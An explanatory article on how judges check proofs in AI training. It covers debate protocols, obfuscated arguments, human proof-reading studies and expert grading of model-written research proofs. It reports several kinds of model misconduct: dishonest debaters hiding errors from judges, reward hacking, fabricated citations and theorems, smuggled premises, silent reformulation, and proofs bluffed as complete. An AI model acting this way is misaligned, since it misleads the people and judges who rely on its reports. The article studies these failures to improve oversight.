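The judge may reject any step it can't justify, because the burden of proof is on the author. In training, unlike in peer review, the judge doesn't have to convince anyone that a rejected proof is wrong. This policy makes invalid proofs easy to penalise, but the judge also rejects valid proofs with gaps it can't fill. The model can respond by writing out more steps, which makes each step easier to check but gives the judge more steps to check.

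### Spot checks and the PCP theorem

Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps, one of them bad, and a judge with limited time checks ten at random. The chance of finding the bad step is 10/1,000, or 1 per cent. The judge would need to check 500 steps for an even chance. If the proof has a million steps, the chance with ten checks is 1 in 100,000.

For formal proofs, there is a way around this. In the 1990s, Arora, Lund and colleagues proved what is now called the PCP theorem (for "probabilistically checkable proofs") in *Proof Verification and the Hardness of Approximation Problems*. It shows that an author can rewrite a formal proof in a format that allows a random test, which reads only a fixed number of bits however long the proof is. The test always accepts a correctly rewritten proof, and if the statement is false, it rejects any attempted proof with probability at least 1/2. The probability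 that ten independent tests all miss a false statement is therefore at most 1/1,024.

| Length of the original proof | Chance that ten random steps include the one bad step | Chance that ten PCP tests reject a false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 1% | at least 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 steps | 0.001% | at least 99.9% |

The format works by spreading every error over the whole text, which it does partly by using polynomials. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, and the graphs of two different polynomials of degree at most 999 meet in at most 999 points. Any 1,000 numbers determine a polynomial of degree at most 999 that takes those numbers as its values at 1, 2, …, 1,000, and this polynomial can then be evaluated at a million points. Changing one of the original numbers produces a different polynomial, which agrees with the old one at no more than 999 of the million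 points. Checking one of these points at random therefore reveals the change more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

The hard part of the theorem is checking the text without a correct copy to compare it with. The test reads a few random places, and from these it must establish that the text describes such a curve and that the numbers behind the curve obey the rules of the logic.

The theorem applies only when the formal system is fixed, the statement is formal and the test may read all of it, and the author already has a complete formal proof to rewrite. It protects only against statements that have no proof of the permitted length. It gives no guarantee about a flawed attempt to prove a true statement, such as the argument about the circle that never shows that a shortest curve exists.

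Because of these conditions, the theorem doesn't apply directly to prose. The rewriting procedure operates on symbols that follow exact rules, and a sentence such as "the general case is similar" doesn't specify which symbols to write. Someone would first have to formalise the whole argument. A program such as Lean could then check every line in time roughly proportional to the formal proof's length, so the special format would shorten only the part of the work that takes the least effort.

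### Debate

Another way to reduce the judge's work is to have a second model look for the error. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this method, called debate, in 2018. One model defends a claim and splits its argument into parts. The second model picks a part to challenge as mistaken, the first splits that part further, and so on until the disputed piece is small enough for a weaker judge, human or machine, to assess.

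If the defender halves what remains of a 1,024-step proof each round, the debate reaches a single step after ten rounds. An opponent who knew where the horse proof fails would steer the debate to the step from one horse to two, and the judge would only have to notice that the two groups share no horse.

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* recalls the original result that, in theory, debate lets a judge with polynomial time settle any problem in PSPACE. This class contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the opponent always knows which half contains the mistake. An opponent who has to guess at each of the ten rounds reaches the one bad step with probability 1/1,024, which is no better than checking one step at random.

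### Obfuscated arguments

In 2020 Barnes and Christiano reported on debates in which people argued about physics questions in front of human judges. They had found fixes for several dishonest tactics, such as evasion and ambiguous wording, but a dishonest debater could still often construct a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong but not which step contained the error. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

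We can know that a claim is false without knowing where the argument for it fails, as an example from arithmetic shows. If p is an odd prime, 2^(p−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by p. But 2¹⁴ is 16,384, which leaves remainder 4 when divided by 15, so 15 is not prime. This calculation doesn't reveal the factors 3 and 5. Similar tests are fast even for numbers with hundreds of digits, but nobody knows a fast way to factor such numbers on an ordinary computer.

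Now let N be the product of two different large primes that neither debater knows. A dishonest debater arguing that N is prime divides the range from 2 to √N into 1,000 intervals and claims, for each one, that it contains no factor of N. Exactly one of these claims is false. The opponent can run the fast test and be confident that N is not prime, but identifying the interval that contains a factor would mean making progress on factoring N. If the opponent guesses correctly, the dishonest debater divides that interval into 1,000 smaller ones.

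The opponent could instead present the fast test, with a proof that it works. The dishonest debater can then give the same reply, that one of the steps is wrong but no one can tell which. In both cases the judge sees a long argument in which nearly every step they check is correct, and a critic who can't point to an error.

Barnes and Christiano, who use a similar example, don't think it would defeat debate in practice. The honest debater could explain that factoring is hard, so failing to find the false interval means little, whereas someone would probably have found an error in the proof of the test. Barnes and Christiano found no such difference in the physics debates, where honest arguments were also long and fragile. One had about 30 separate claims with less than half of it written out, and the largest disagreement over any final claim was between probabilities of about 100 and 96 per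 cent. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure about a single claim to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

They concluded that debate can be trusted only where random checks would also find the flaw. For random checks to find it, the argument must be short enough, or so well supported that it fails only if many of its steps are wrong. A developer who can run that many checks can have the model write out the whole argument and check all of it.

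Proofs written by a model may be less vulnerable to this problem than arguments about physics. In a 2025 comment on a newer protocol, Beth Barnes observed that mathematical concepts can let debaters tell quickly whether a proposed lemma is correct, and therefore which part of the argument to attack. That depends on how well the opponent understands the subject. Barnes and Christiano point out that mathematicians have believed some incorrect proofs for years.

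### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes the newer protocol, in which the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. The prover splits a claim into subclaims, and the opponent, now called the estimator, states how probable they are, separately and in combination. The prover then picks a subclaim and bets that the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. The next round is about that subclaim, and in the last round the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true.

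If the prover bets that a probability p is too low, it gains 1 − p in the last round when the claim is true and loses p when it is false. Suppose the prover has offered the 1,000 intervals and the debate ends after one split. The estimator gives each claim a probability of 99.9 per cent, but it also gives probability 1 to exactly one of them being false, and so probability 0 to N being prime. The prover doesn't know which claim is false either. If it bets "too low" on a random interval, it gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the other, so its average gain is zero. The average is also zero if it bets "too high". The estimator can therefore reject the argument without locating the error.

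The problem arises when an honest prover has a valid proof with 1,000 necessary steps. A dishonest estimator can again claim that each step is 99.9 per cent likely to be correct and that exactly one is wrong. The prover bets "too low" on any step and wins 0.001 every time. In this simplified version, the valid proof therefore earns only 0.001 more than the obfuscated one, a difference that could easily be lost in the noise of training.

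Brown-Cohen and colleagues deal with this by requiring a condition called stability. A split is ρ-stable if, for every ε, an error probability of at most ε in each subclaim's answer means an error probability of at most ρε in the answer to the whole claim. Their example of a stable argument concerns a drug that two thirds of all studies found effective. Critics would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies to remove the majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. For a proof that needs all of its 1,000 steps, ρ is 1,000, because a 0.1 per cent chance of error in each step can add up to certainty that one of them is wrong.

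The main theorem gives a lower and an upper bound on the prover's average reward. If an honest prover can answer every subclaim correctly and has a ρ-stable way to split the argument over d levels, it receives at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does. For any prover, honest or not, there is an estimator that limits the average reward to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions the prover answers correctly, plus a small amount η. The upper bound doesn't require stability. The protocol may therefore fail to reward a valid but unstable argument, but it still doesn't give the prover an incentive to make false claims.

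The guarantee is weak for ordinary proofs. Halving a proof of 1,024 steps ten times gives ρ = 2 and d = 10, so the honest prover is guaranteed only 1/2¹¹, or about 0.0005. For the reward to favour correct answers, η must be smaller than that. The bound on the estimator's computation grows with 1/η², which is more than four million here. Checking all 1,024 steps would take far less computation.

Barnes made the same point about the 2025 version in the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a shorter account of the work. In her view, the stability condition excluded any proof that needs all its steps to be correct, and the protocol did not solve the examples in the original post on obfuscated arguments. The definition of stability has since changed. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who are now among the authors, found and corrected an error in the first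 version's main theorem that came from the old definition. The revised condition no longer excludes proofs that need every step to be correct, but the calculation shows that it makes the reward for them tiny.

The theorem shows that a good estimator exists, but its construction uses the true answers at every stage, so a developer can't run it and has to hope that training finds something similar. Irving adds in the comments that the estimator must know what the prover knows, since a much stronger prover could hide flaws from it. The guarantee covers only average rewards, so individual verdicts can be wrong. The judge can also make systematic mistakes, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists as an open problem for the protocol. It is also unknown how many important questions have stable arguments.

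An early attempt to train models this way did not work. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used small models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on questions about long reading passages. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The larger models showed no clear improvement either. Guan and Hou attribute this to a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn, but they also list model size and shallow debates among the likely causes, and their experiment can't separate these explanations. They did not test obfuscated arguments, and they say the result does not refute the theory.

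Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring debaters to supply Lean proofs for all mathematical subclaims, and using the debate protocol for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

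## How students and mathematicians judge written proofs

In debate, as in most ways of training on proofs, someone or something must eventually decide whether a step follows. People still set the standard for proofs in prose, since developers test their automated judges against the verdicts of human experts. A few education researchers have observed people judging proofs, mostly very short ones.

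### Eight students and four arguments

Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, interviewed all eight students in a course that introduces undergraduates to proof at an American state university, for about an hour each. The students first tried to prove that, for any positive whole number n, if n² is a multiple of 3, then so is n. Two succeeded. All eight then judged four attempts to prove the same theorem, which students from an earlier year had handed in for a take-home test.

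Only one of the four proofs is valid. It shows that if a number isn't a multiple of 3, and so has the form 3k + 1 or 3k + 2, its square is one more than a multiple of 3. Another attempt treats odd and even numbers separately, which has nothing to do with divisibility by 3, and contains several algebra mistakes, including the equation n² = 9n². A third goes from n² = 3x to n × n = 3x and then to "Thus 3 divides n", without justifying the last step. The last begins correctly with the assumption that n² is a multiple of 3, but its next line is n = 3m, which is what it has to prove. The rest shows only the converse, that n² is a multiple of 3 if n is.

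| Argument | Valid? | First verdicts | Final verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remainders (3k + 1, 3k + 2) | Yes | 5 accept, 3 unsure | 8 accept |
| Odd and even | No | 3 accept, 1 unsure, 4 reject | 3 accept, 5 reject |
| Gap | No | 1 accept, 3 unsure, 4 reject | 2 accept, 6 reject |
| Converse | No | 4 accept, 2 unsure, 2 reject | 1 accept, 7 reject |

Only 15 of the students' 32 first verdicts were right, which Selden and Selden compare to chance. The comparison is slightly harsh, because nine of the other verdicts were "unsure", and deciding those by coin toss would have raised the expected total to 19 or 20. But rejecting every argument without reading it would have given 24 right verdicts. A more informative figure is the rejection rate for invalid arguments, which was 10 of 24, or 42 per cent, on first reading.

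The eight students looked for errors and found many. Five commented on notation such as n² = 9n². But the argument about odd and even numbers, which had the most visible mistakes, was still accepted by three students at the end, more than either of the other invalid arguments. One student spent 15 minutes on it and then accepted it, apart from what the student took to be a minor notational error. The converse argument, by contrast, is short and tidy, and half the students accepted it at first. One said she liked it and wrote that it was the easiest of the four to understand. Only the two students who had proved the theorem themselves pointed out that it proves the converse.

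Selden and Selden conclude that the students relied on a feeling of understanding and on surface features. They count calculations as surface features, though checking a calculation means checking an inference. The students mostly neglected to check whether the lines, taken together, led from the assumption to the theorem. This was not apparent from how they described reading proofs, because they said they went step by step and made sure that everything had support.

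By the end of the interviews, 26 of the students' 32 verdicts were right. The students had reread the arguments by then, but the interviewer, who was their own instructor, had also answered questions about how proofs work and stopped accepting "unsure" as a final answer. Without a comparison group, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from rereading alone.

Other studies also suggest that readers sometimes judge proofs by their form. Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, describes a 2005 experiment in which he and Lara Alcock gave 13 mathematics undergraduates a flawed proof from real analysis. Six rejected it, but only two of them for a legitimate mathematical reason. He also cites a 1989 study by Martin and Harel, in which trainee primary teachers accepted flawed arguments set out in the traditional two columns and rejected valid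 ones written as paragraphs. The 1989 study is more direct evidence of judging by form, because layout doesn't affect whether a step follows.

### The same arguments in front of mathematicians

Weber gave the four student arguments to eight research mathematicians, none of them a specialist in number theory. All eight rejected the odd-and-even argument and the converse argument. One dismissed the converse argument as soon as he reached the line that assumes the conclusion. This kind of flaw is easy to see in a four-line argument, but Demski needed much longer to find it in model-written proofs.

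The mathematicians then read up to four harder arguments, which Weber presented as ones a colleague might submit to a journal. One was a fake Weber had written, which claimed to prove that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. It supposes that there are only finitely many, multiplies them and adds 4. The result also leaves remainder 1, and the argument asserts that every such number has a prime factor that leaves remainder 1 too. The theorem is true but the assertion is false, since 9 leaves remainder 1 and its only prime factor is 3. The proof would construct 9 if 5 were the only prime of this kind. All eight mathematicians rejected the argument.

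Excluding the argument with the gap, the mathematicians correctly rejected 24 out of 24. For arguments like these, their rate is well above 50 per cent, the level beyond which preference training favours the valid proof however much raters like polish. The students' rate on first reading, 42 per cent, is in the range where raters' taste for polish decides the outcome. The comparison is rough, because Weber's participants judged one argument at a time and may have rejected an argument without finding the real flaw. A nine-line argument with one false general statement is also much easier to judge than a proof of several pages.

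In the recordings, seven of the eight mathematicians began by identifying the structure of the argument, such as proof by contradiction or by cases, and checking that its assumptions suited that structure. Then they went through the proof line by line. Weber counted 225 occasions on which a mathematician read a statement that could be judged true or false. The mathematicians accepted 122 of these statements at once without comment, rejected 20 and could not decide about 6. In the other 77 cases, they doubted the statement at first but then convinced themselves it was true.

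They seldom settled such a doubt with a proof. Weber classified 15 of the 77 explanations as proper sub-proofs and 33 as informal arguments based on the properties of the numbers involved. In another 19 cases the mathematician relied on examples, and twice on a single example. One participant had to decide whether 3ᵃ + 1 leaves remainder 2 on division by 8 for every even a, tried a = 2, got 10 and moved on. The statement is true, so the check did not lead to a mistake, but a reader who tested the horse proof only on a group of ten horses would have missed its error.

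The mathematicians disagreed most about the argument with the gap. Five called it invalid, two called it valid and one said that it depended. All eight noticed the missing step and knew a standard theorem that would supply it, namely that a prime that divides a product divides one of the factors. They were unsure whether a student on that course could use the theorem without saying so. A judge that has to accept or reject such a proof needs to know what the author may assume, which isn't stated in the proof.

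Writing affected at least one expert verdict too. One mathematician rejected the valid remainders argument because its first three lines were awkward.

Six of the eight mathematicians in Weber's study said they would check a student's proof differently from a mathematician's. Four said they would tend to assume a strange-looking statement was wrong if a student had written it, but would work harder to justify it if a mathematician had. One said he usually skips the proofs in journal papers if the result convinces him. Weber did not put different names on the same argument, so the study did not measure how much the author's identity changes the verdict. If the mathematicians described themselves accurately, they may also give the benefit of the doubt to a model that writes like a professional, though Weber did not ask them about this.

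### Where readers look

Thinking aloud may change how people read, and people are not always good at describing what they do. Several of Weber's mathematicians said they first skim a proof to get the big picture, but Inglis and Alcock report in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* that Weber told them nobody did this while he was recording. Inglis and Alcock therefore tracked the eye movements of beginning undergraduates and research mathematicians judging purported proofs.

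The undergraduates spent a larger share of their time on surface features. The mathematicians moved their eyes back and forth between consecutive lines more often, which Inglis and Alcock take as a sign that they put more effort into working out warrants, the usually unstated reasons why one line follows from another. In the argument with the gap, the warrant would be the theorem about primes dividing products. A reader can understand both "n × n = 3x" and "Thus 3 divides n" without asking why the second follows from the first.

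This evidence fits the interviews and doesn't depend on what readers say about themselves, but it is still indirect. A reader whose eyes return to the previous line may be checking an inference or may have lost their place, and a reader can look at a formula for a long time because they are checking it.

Inglis and Alcock also cite Healy and Hoyles, who found that school students expected algebraic arguments to get the best marks from their teachers, even when the algebra was nonsense. Whether or not the students were right, one who acted on that belief to get marks would write more algebra but no better proofs. Reward hacking in a model can develop the same way, except that the model learns what the marker rewards by trial and error during training.

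### Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem

Experts have also accepted an invalid proof for years. In 1879 the English mathematician Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that countries sharing a border have different colours. In 1890 Percy Heawood showed that the proof was invalid.

Every map has a country with at most five neighbours. Kempe removed such a country, coloured the rest of the map with four colours and looked for a way to put the country back. If its neighbours use only three colours, it can have the fourth. If they use all four, he freed one by swapping two colours in part of the map. For example, he could start at a red neighbour and take all the red and green countries reachable from it through other such countries. Exchanging red and green in this patch leaves the map correctly coloured and turns the red neighbour green.

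For a country with four neighbours, one swap is always enough. With five neighbours, one case needs two swaps. Suppose that the neighbours, going round in order, are red, blue, red, green and yellow. Kempe wanted to recolour both red ones so that red became free:

1. A chain of blue and yellow countries cuts the first red neighbour off from the green one. Swapping red and green around the first red neighbour therefore makes it green and leaves the existing green neighbour alone.
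2. A chain of blue and green countries cuts the second red neighbour off from the yellow one. Swapping red and yellow around the second red neighbour therefore makes it yellow and leaves the existing yellow neighbour alone.

(If either chain is missing, a single swap frees a colour.) Both statements are correct for the map as it was first coloured. But the two chains can cross at a blue country, and then the red-and-yellow swap may turn part of the blue-and-yellow chain red. That breaks the barrier that the red-and-green swap relies on. If the red-and-green patch now reaches the green neighbour, the swap turns that neighbour red, and red is no longer free. Heawood drew a map on which this happens.

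A reader who checks each swap against the original colouring will find nothing wrong, because the error lies in doing one swap after the other. The conclusion would not have raised suspicion either, since it is true. Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* recounts that mathematicians proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer that worked through thousands of cases, and that a machine-checked proof followed in 2005. But Heawood could not repair Kempe's proof, and rescued only enough of the argument to prove that five colours suffice.

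We can't infer from one famous example how often this happens, and we don't know how many of Kempe's readers worked through the case with two swaps. Reviewers can also find errors much faster. After Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's last theorem in 1993, a peer reviewer found a significant flaw, and Wiles spent another year repairing it.

### How far expert graders agree

Selden and Selden assumed that mathematicians agree almost uniformly about which arguments are proofs. Inglis and Alcock found that mathematicians sometimes appear to disagree even about short arguments. People who grade olympiad solutions have now provided figures for longer proofs.

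Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted errors, each meant to lower the mark by a certain number of points. Two annotators graded the 48 resulting solutions from 0 to 7. They gave the same mark to 58 per cent of the solutions and were within one point of each other on 85 per cent, but they differed by at least three points on three solutions. In a second set of 50 solutions, in which a language model had inserted the errors, two experts gave the same mark to 51 per cent but never differed by more than one point.

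Graders should agree more often on whether to accept a proof than on what score it deserves, because two graders can both reject a proof and still give it different partial credit. For accept-or-reject grading, Ospanov and colleagues cite agreement of about 90.4 per cent, a figure they attribute to *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck and colleagues' large collection of model-written proofs.

Suppose that every proof has one correct verdict and that two graders get it wrong independently and equally often. Agreement of 90.4 per cent then means that each grader is wrong about 5 per cent of the time. A perfect judge compared with one such grader would seem to be wrong about one proof in twenty. The 5 per cent estimate is too low if graders tend to overlook the same flaws, because they then agree when both are wrong, as Kempe's readers did. We can't tell from the agreement rate alone how much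 too low it is.

The AI judges that Ospanov and colleagues tested agreed with the human marks less closely than the two annotators agreed with each other.

### Tao's lost signal

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Live Science that terrible mathematicians used to also be terrible mathematical writers who emphasised the wrong things. "But AI has broken that signal," he said. That signal is the "smell" that he and Klowden describe.

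The experiments support the assumption that the way a proof is written influences readers' verdicts on it. The evidence is good for students and trainee teachers but thin for mathematicians, where it consists of one rejected proof and eight people's accounts of their own habits.

None of these experiments measured whether bad writing really used to go with bad mathematics. The student arguments give mixed evidence. The odd-and-even argument is both messy and wrong, as Tao would expect, but the converse argument is tidy and wrong, and the only valid proof of the four is the one whose wording put a mathematician off. Four homework answers are a small sample compared with the mathematics Tao has read, and he may well be right about professional work.

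The claim that AI has broken the signal is also expert opinion, though Demski's experience agrees with it. The proof-reading experiments used arguments written by people, so they don't test this. The solutions with planted errors come closer, because most of their text comes from a correct solution and the quality of the writing reveals little about whether they are correct. But Ospanov and colleagues measured whether two graders agreed, and the graders used a marking scheme that listed what a correct solution should contain. To test Tao's claim directly, researchers would have to give mathematicians valid and invalid proofs in both good and bad prose, without a marking scheme, and compare the rejection rates.

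## What experts found in proofs written by AI systems

In July 2025 a general-purpose OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, according to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). That is a gold-medal score, equivalent to full marks on five of the six problems. Olympiad markers can work from an official solution and a marking scheme, but a mathematician reading a proof of a new research result has neither, and the proof may rest on papers that only a few specialists know. Since February 2026, a series of tests called First Proof has provided the most careful record of how experts judge machine-written proofs of research results.

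### Ten unpublished problems

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posed ten questions from their own research for the first round. They had answered all ten but had not published the answers, which they kept encrypted for a short time, so a model could not have learned them from its training text. Anyone could submit attempts during the following week. Mathematicians discussed the attempts on an online forum, but nobody formally graded them or verified how much a person had helped.

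The organisers also gave the problems to two leading models of the time, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. The models confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two proofs held up under expert review, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*.

OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the same problems and published its attempts on 14 February. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that, based on feedback from experts, at least six of them (problems 2, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) had a high chance of being correct. On 20 February, after reading the organisers' commentary and further analysis by others, the company removed problem 2 from the list because it now believed that attempt was incorrect. Scientific American reported that, among the entries in general, experts questioned credible-looking solutions almost as soon as the organisers released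 their answers.

OpenAI's model also had human help. Staff sometimes suggested that it retry a promising strategy, and they asked it to expand parts of some proofs after hearing from experts. For some problems, they chose the best of a few attempts by human judgement. This selection favours flaws that the selector tends to miss, just as training on a judge's verdicts favours flaws that the judge misses.

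### Four ways to fail at research level

The organisers wrote comments on how the models failed at each question. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) sorts these failures into four kinds.

The simplest error is the fabricated citation. On an algebraic topology question, several runs cited nonexistent lemmas attributed to Hill, Hopkins and Ravenel, and in at least one run the model seems to have invented an entire paper. A reader can catch this by looking up the source, without understanding the argument.

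A smuggled premise is a substantial claim that the model states without proof or citation, as if everyone in the field knew it. It is harder to catch because there is no source to look up. The example comes from a question by Martin Hairer about the random fields of quantum field theory. He asked whether a certain probability distribution and a shifted copy of it are equivalent, meaning they agree on which events have probability zero. The opposite extreme is mutual singularity, where a single complete sample is enough to tell the two distributions apart.

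A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 51 per cent of the time can each produce any sequence of 100 tosses, so the distributions of those sequences are equivalent. With infinitely many tosses, the two distributions are mutually singular, because the long-run share of heads shows which coin was tossed.

The distributions in Hairer's question are mutually singular, but the model answered that they are equivalent. It assumed that the distribution is equivalent to a simpler, well-understood one, which is false in three dimensions, and called this "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". The rest of the proof followed correctly from that premise, so a judge that checked only whether each step followed from the one before would have found no error after it. The premise itself reads like ordinary background.

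In the third kind, silent reformulation, the model solves a different problem. Lauren Williams asked for a Markov chain (a process that jumps at random between states) with a given long-run distribution, and ruled out trivial answers that build the distribution into the jump rules. The model used a standard method that produces such an answer. In other runs, it replaced the family of polynomials in the question with a related family for which the answer was already known.

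The last kind is what Banerjee and Bhattacharjee call a local-to-global compatibility gap. Every piece of the argument is correct, but nothing shows that the pieces fit together. A simple example is a Möbius band, the loop made by giving a strip of paper a half twist and joining its ends. One can paint one side of any short stretch red and the other blue, but one cannot paint the whole band this way because it has only one side. On Mohammed Abouzaid's question about smoothing a surface with corners, the model correctly proved that a smoothing exists near each corner, but it did not check that its adjustments around different corners agree where they overlap. Abouzaid commented that such a proof looks complete. Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem had a similar defect, since each of his colour swaps was correct by itself but not always in combination.

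To study the first two kinds more closely, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model than those the organisers used, write eight proofs for three of the questions. All eight were wrong. An automatic search matched 16 of their 22 citations to real papers and left six uncertain, but none was confirmed as fabricated. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee then read the proofs by hand and found that each depended on at least one unsupported premise. In four of the proofs, no phrase such as "standard argument" signalled the unsupported premise, so an automated search for such phrases missed them. In one of these, the model applied a real theorem about integrals to a case with an extra twisting factor that the theorem does not cover.

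The audit covered only eight proofs, and its three questions were chosen because the organisers' comments already linked them to fabricated citations or smuggled premises, so it can't show how common each failure is. It does show that a proof can pass a citation check and still depend on a false claim.

### Thirty referees and 39 proofs

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, June 2026) reported a more controlled test on ten new unpublished problems, each with a human proof of at most eight pages. The organisers ran every system themselves, with one attempt per problem and no human help. The four systems were ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own and three harnesses, which are programs that call publicly available models many times to draft and check work. ProofCouncil came from a team based mainly at ETH Zürich, the Moonshot harness from the University of California, Los Angeles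 (UCLA), and Momus from Princeton.

About 30 specialists graded the proofs at a meeting at Harvard. The submissions were labelled with animal names, and two or three specialists reported on each. They could judge a proof essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or worth rejecting. The organisers told them to count a revision as minor if they would trust a specialist to fix the error without reviewing the correction. This test is a practical way to separate recoverable errors from fatal ones. The editors then settled on one verdict for each submission, which passed if it needed at most minor revisions.

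| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| All submissions | 5 | 12 | 3 | 19 |

ProofCouncil has only nine entries because server errors prevented it from answering problem 6, and the Princeton team reported that technical faults had corrupted parts of its run. In all, 17 of 39 proofs passed, and seven of the ten problems received at least one passing proof. The problems were deliberately difficult. Before the test, the organisers had tried them on several public models, none of which solved any of them.

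The referees repeatedly noticed that the systems wrote out the routine parts of an argument in meticulous detail and passed quickly over the hardest steps. Random spot checks are therefore less useful than they appear, because most of the steps they cover will be routine. A specialist who knows which steps are hard can check those directly.

### Errors in the hardest step

Problem 5 shows how hard such an error can be to spot. The problem is to determine whether a quantity that changes randomly over time, according to a given equation, can have more than one probability distribution that stays unchanged as the process runs. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro correctly answered that it can have at most one, and presented its proof as complete. But at the decisive step, the proof treated a cited theorem as holding everywhere, when it holds only almost everywhere, meaning it can fail in cases that together have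 probability zero.

The distinction matters because the proof needed the property at every point, and a property that holds with probability one can still fail at a particular point. For example, a number picked at random between 0 and 1 is irrational with probability one, but 1/2 is rational. The organisers note that a non-expert would find the error hard to isolate. All three referees recommended rejection. A reward based only on the final answer would have given the proof full marks, since "at most one" is correct.

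ProofCouncil solved the same problem with a valid proof that used a new way to control the irregular term in the equation and established a stronger intermediate result than the human proof did. All three referees rated ProofCouncil's proof essentially flawless. The run cost $313. The mathematicians who contributed the problem had needed four to five weeks to solve it.

The error can also be in a citation. Problem 3 can be stated in terms of coins. Several coins have weights that add up to 1, and each lands heads with probability p when tossed. For which p is the total weight of the heads at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights? The condition fails for p = 0.6, because with two coins of weight 1/2, the total reaches 0.6 only if both land heads, which has probability 0.36.

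The contributors could prove that the property holds for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. They suspect that it holds up to 1/3 but that proving this would be very hard. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro offered a proof up to 1/3 that relied on two lemmas the model attributed to published work, but neither appears in the sources. The referees noted that even a slightly weakened version of one lemma would imply a form of a conjecture that is still open. The proof is a real case of the problem in the earlier example, where an author writes "clearly" before Goldbach's conjecture. UCLA's submission also relied on a comparison theorem that does not appear in the cited literature, and the referees constructed a counterexample to it.

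On problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem essentially equivalent to the statement it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem. The paper contains no such theorem. The deduction from the cited theorem was correct but trivial, so the proof assumed its conclusion.

ProofCouncil's attempt at problem 8 took longer to settle than these cases, which were quick once a referee knew the literature. It relied on a supposedly known fact, but one of its citations covers only a special case and the other is irrelevant. The referees think the fact is probably true. They spent a lot of time looking for a proof and had some ideas, but agreed that proving it would take substantial work. After debating whether to ask for major revisions, they rejected the submission. A judge that looked only for false statements might well have accepted the proof,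 because its flaw was a missing step and the unproved fact may be true.

### Good writing and good mathematics

The referee reports also bear on Tao's claim that AI has broken the link between the quality of the writing and that of the mathematics. The referees found ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's attempt at problem 8 generally lucid and readable, but its most crucial step was a vague paragraph appealing to standard arguments. One referee called its proof for problem 6 "not well written", but all three found it correct and complete. The referees agreed that UCLA's proof for problem 7 was correct but too badly presented to publish.

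These are individual cases, and nobody calculated the correlation between readability and correctness across all 39 submissions. The organisers had also told referees to give any comprehensible, correct proof at least "minor revisions", however poor its exposition. A referee without that instruction might have been harsher, as one of Weber's mathematicians was with an awkwardly worded student proof. Still, the experts found unreadable proofs that were correct and readable ones that were not, so a judge that rewarded readability would have ranked several pairs in the wrong order.

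The reports describe more false confidence than honest failure, but at least four of the 19 rejected submissions were openly incomplete. ProofCouncil's attempt at problem 4 went beyond the existing literature and made clear that the main result remained unproved, yet it received the same verdict as the proof with the invented theorem. Giving both the same verdict is reasonable for counting solved problems. As a training reward, it would give the model no reason to prefer an honest partial result to a bluff, which is the incentive problem Kalai and colleagues warned about.

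The organisers published every report, so other researchers can compare automated checkers with the referees. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) does this with 16 of the proofs. Claims of success based on such checkers need more caution. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that the system Ansatz passed all ten problems of the second batch, but a model verified nine of the solutions, and the tenth is a partial result.

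### Penalties for wrong proofs

In their third batch, the organisers began allowing negative scores for incorrect solutions. First Proof (2026) announced the results on 14 October. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, explains that a blank answer or a result acknowledged as partial received zero for correctness. The rule resembles the penalty for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues propose, except that expert referees decide which proofs are wrong.

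In First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), five systems attempted ten new problems. ProofCouncil, now built mainly on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, answered nine correctly, and GPT-6 Astra on its own answered seven. Every problem was solved by at least one system. Anthropic's Siege harness left several problems unanswered, which the new scoring was meant to encourage. Humanize, a harness built on Kimi K3, whose internals are public, did worst, with major errors in every submission.

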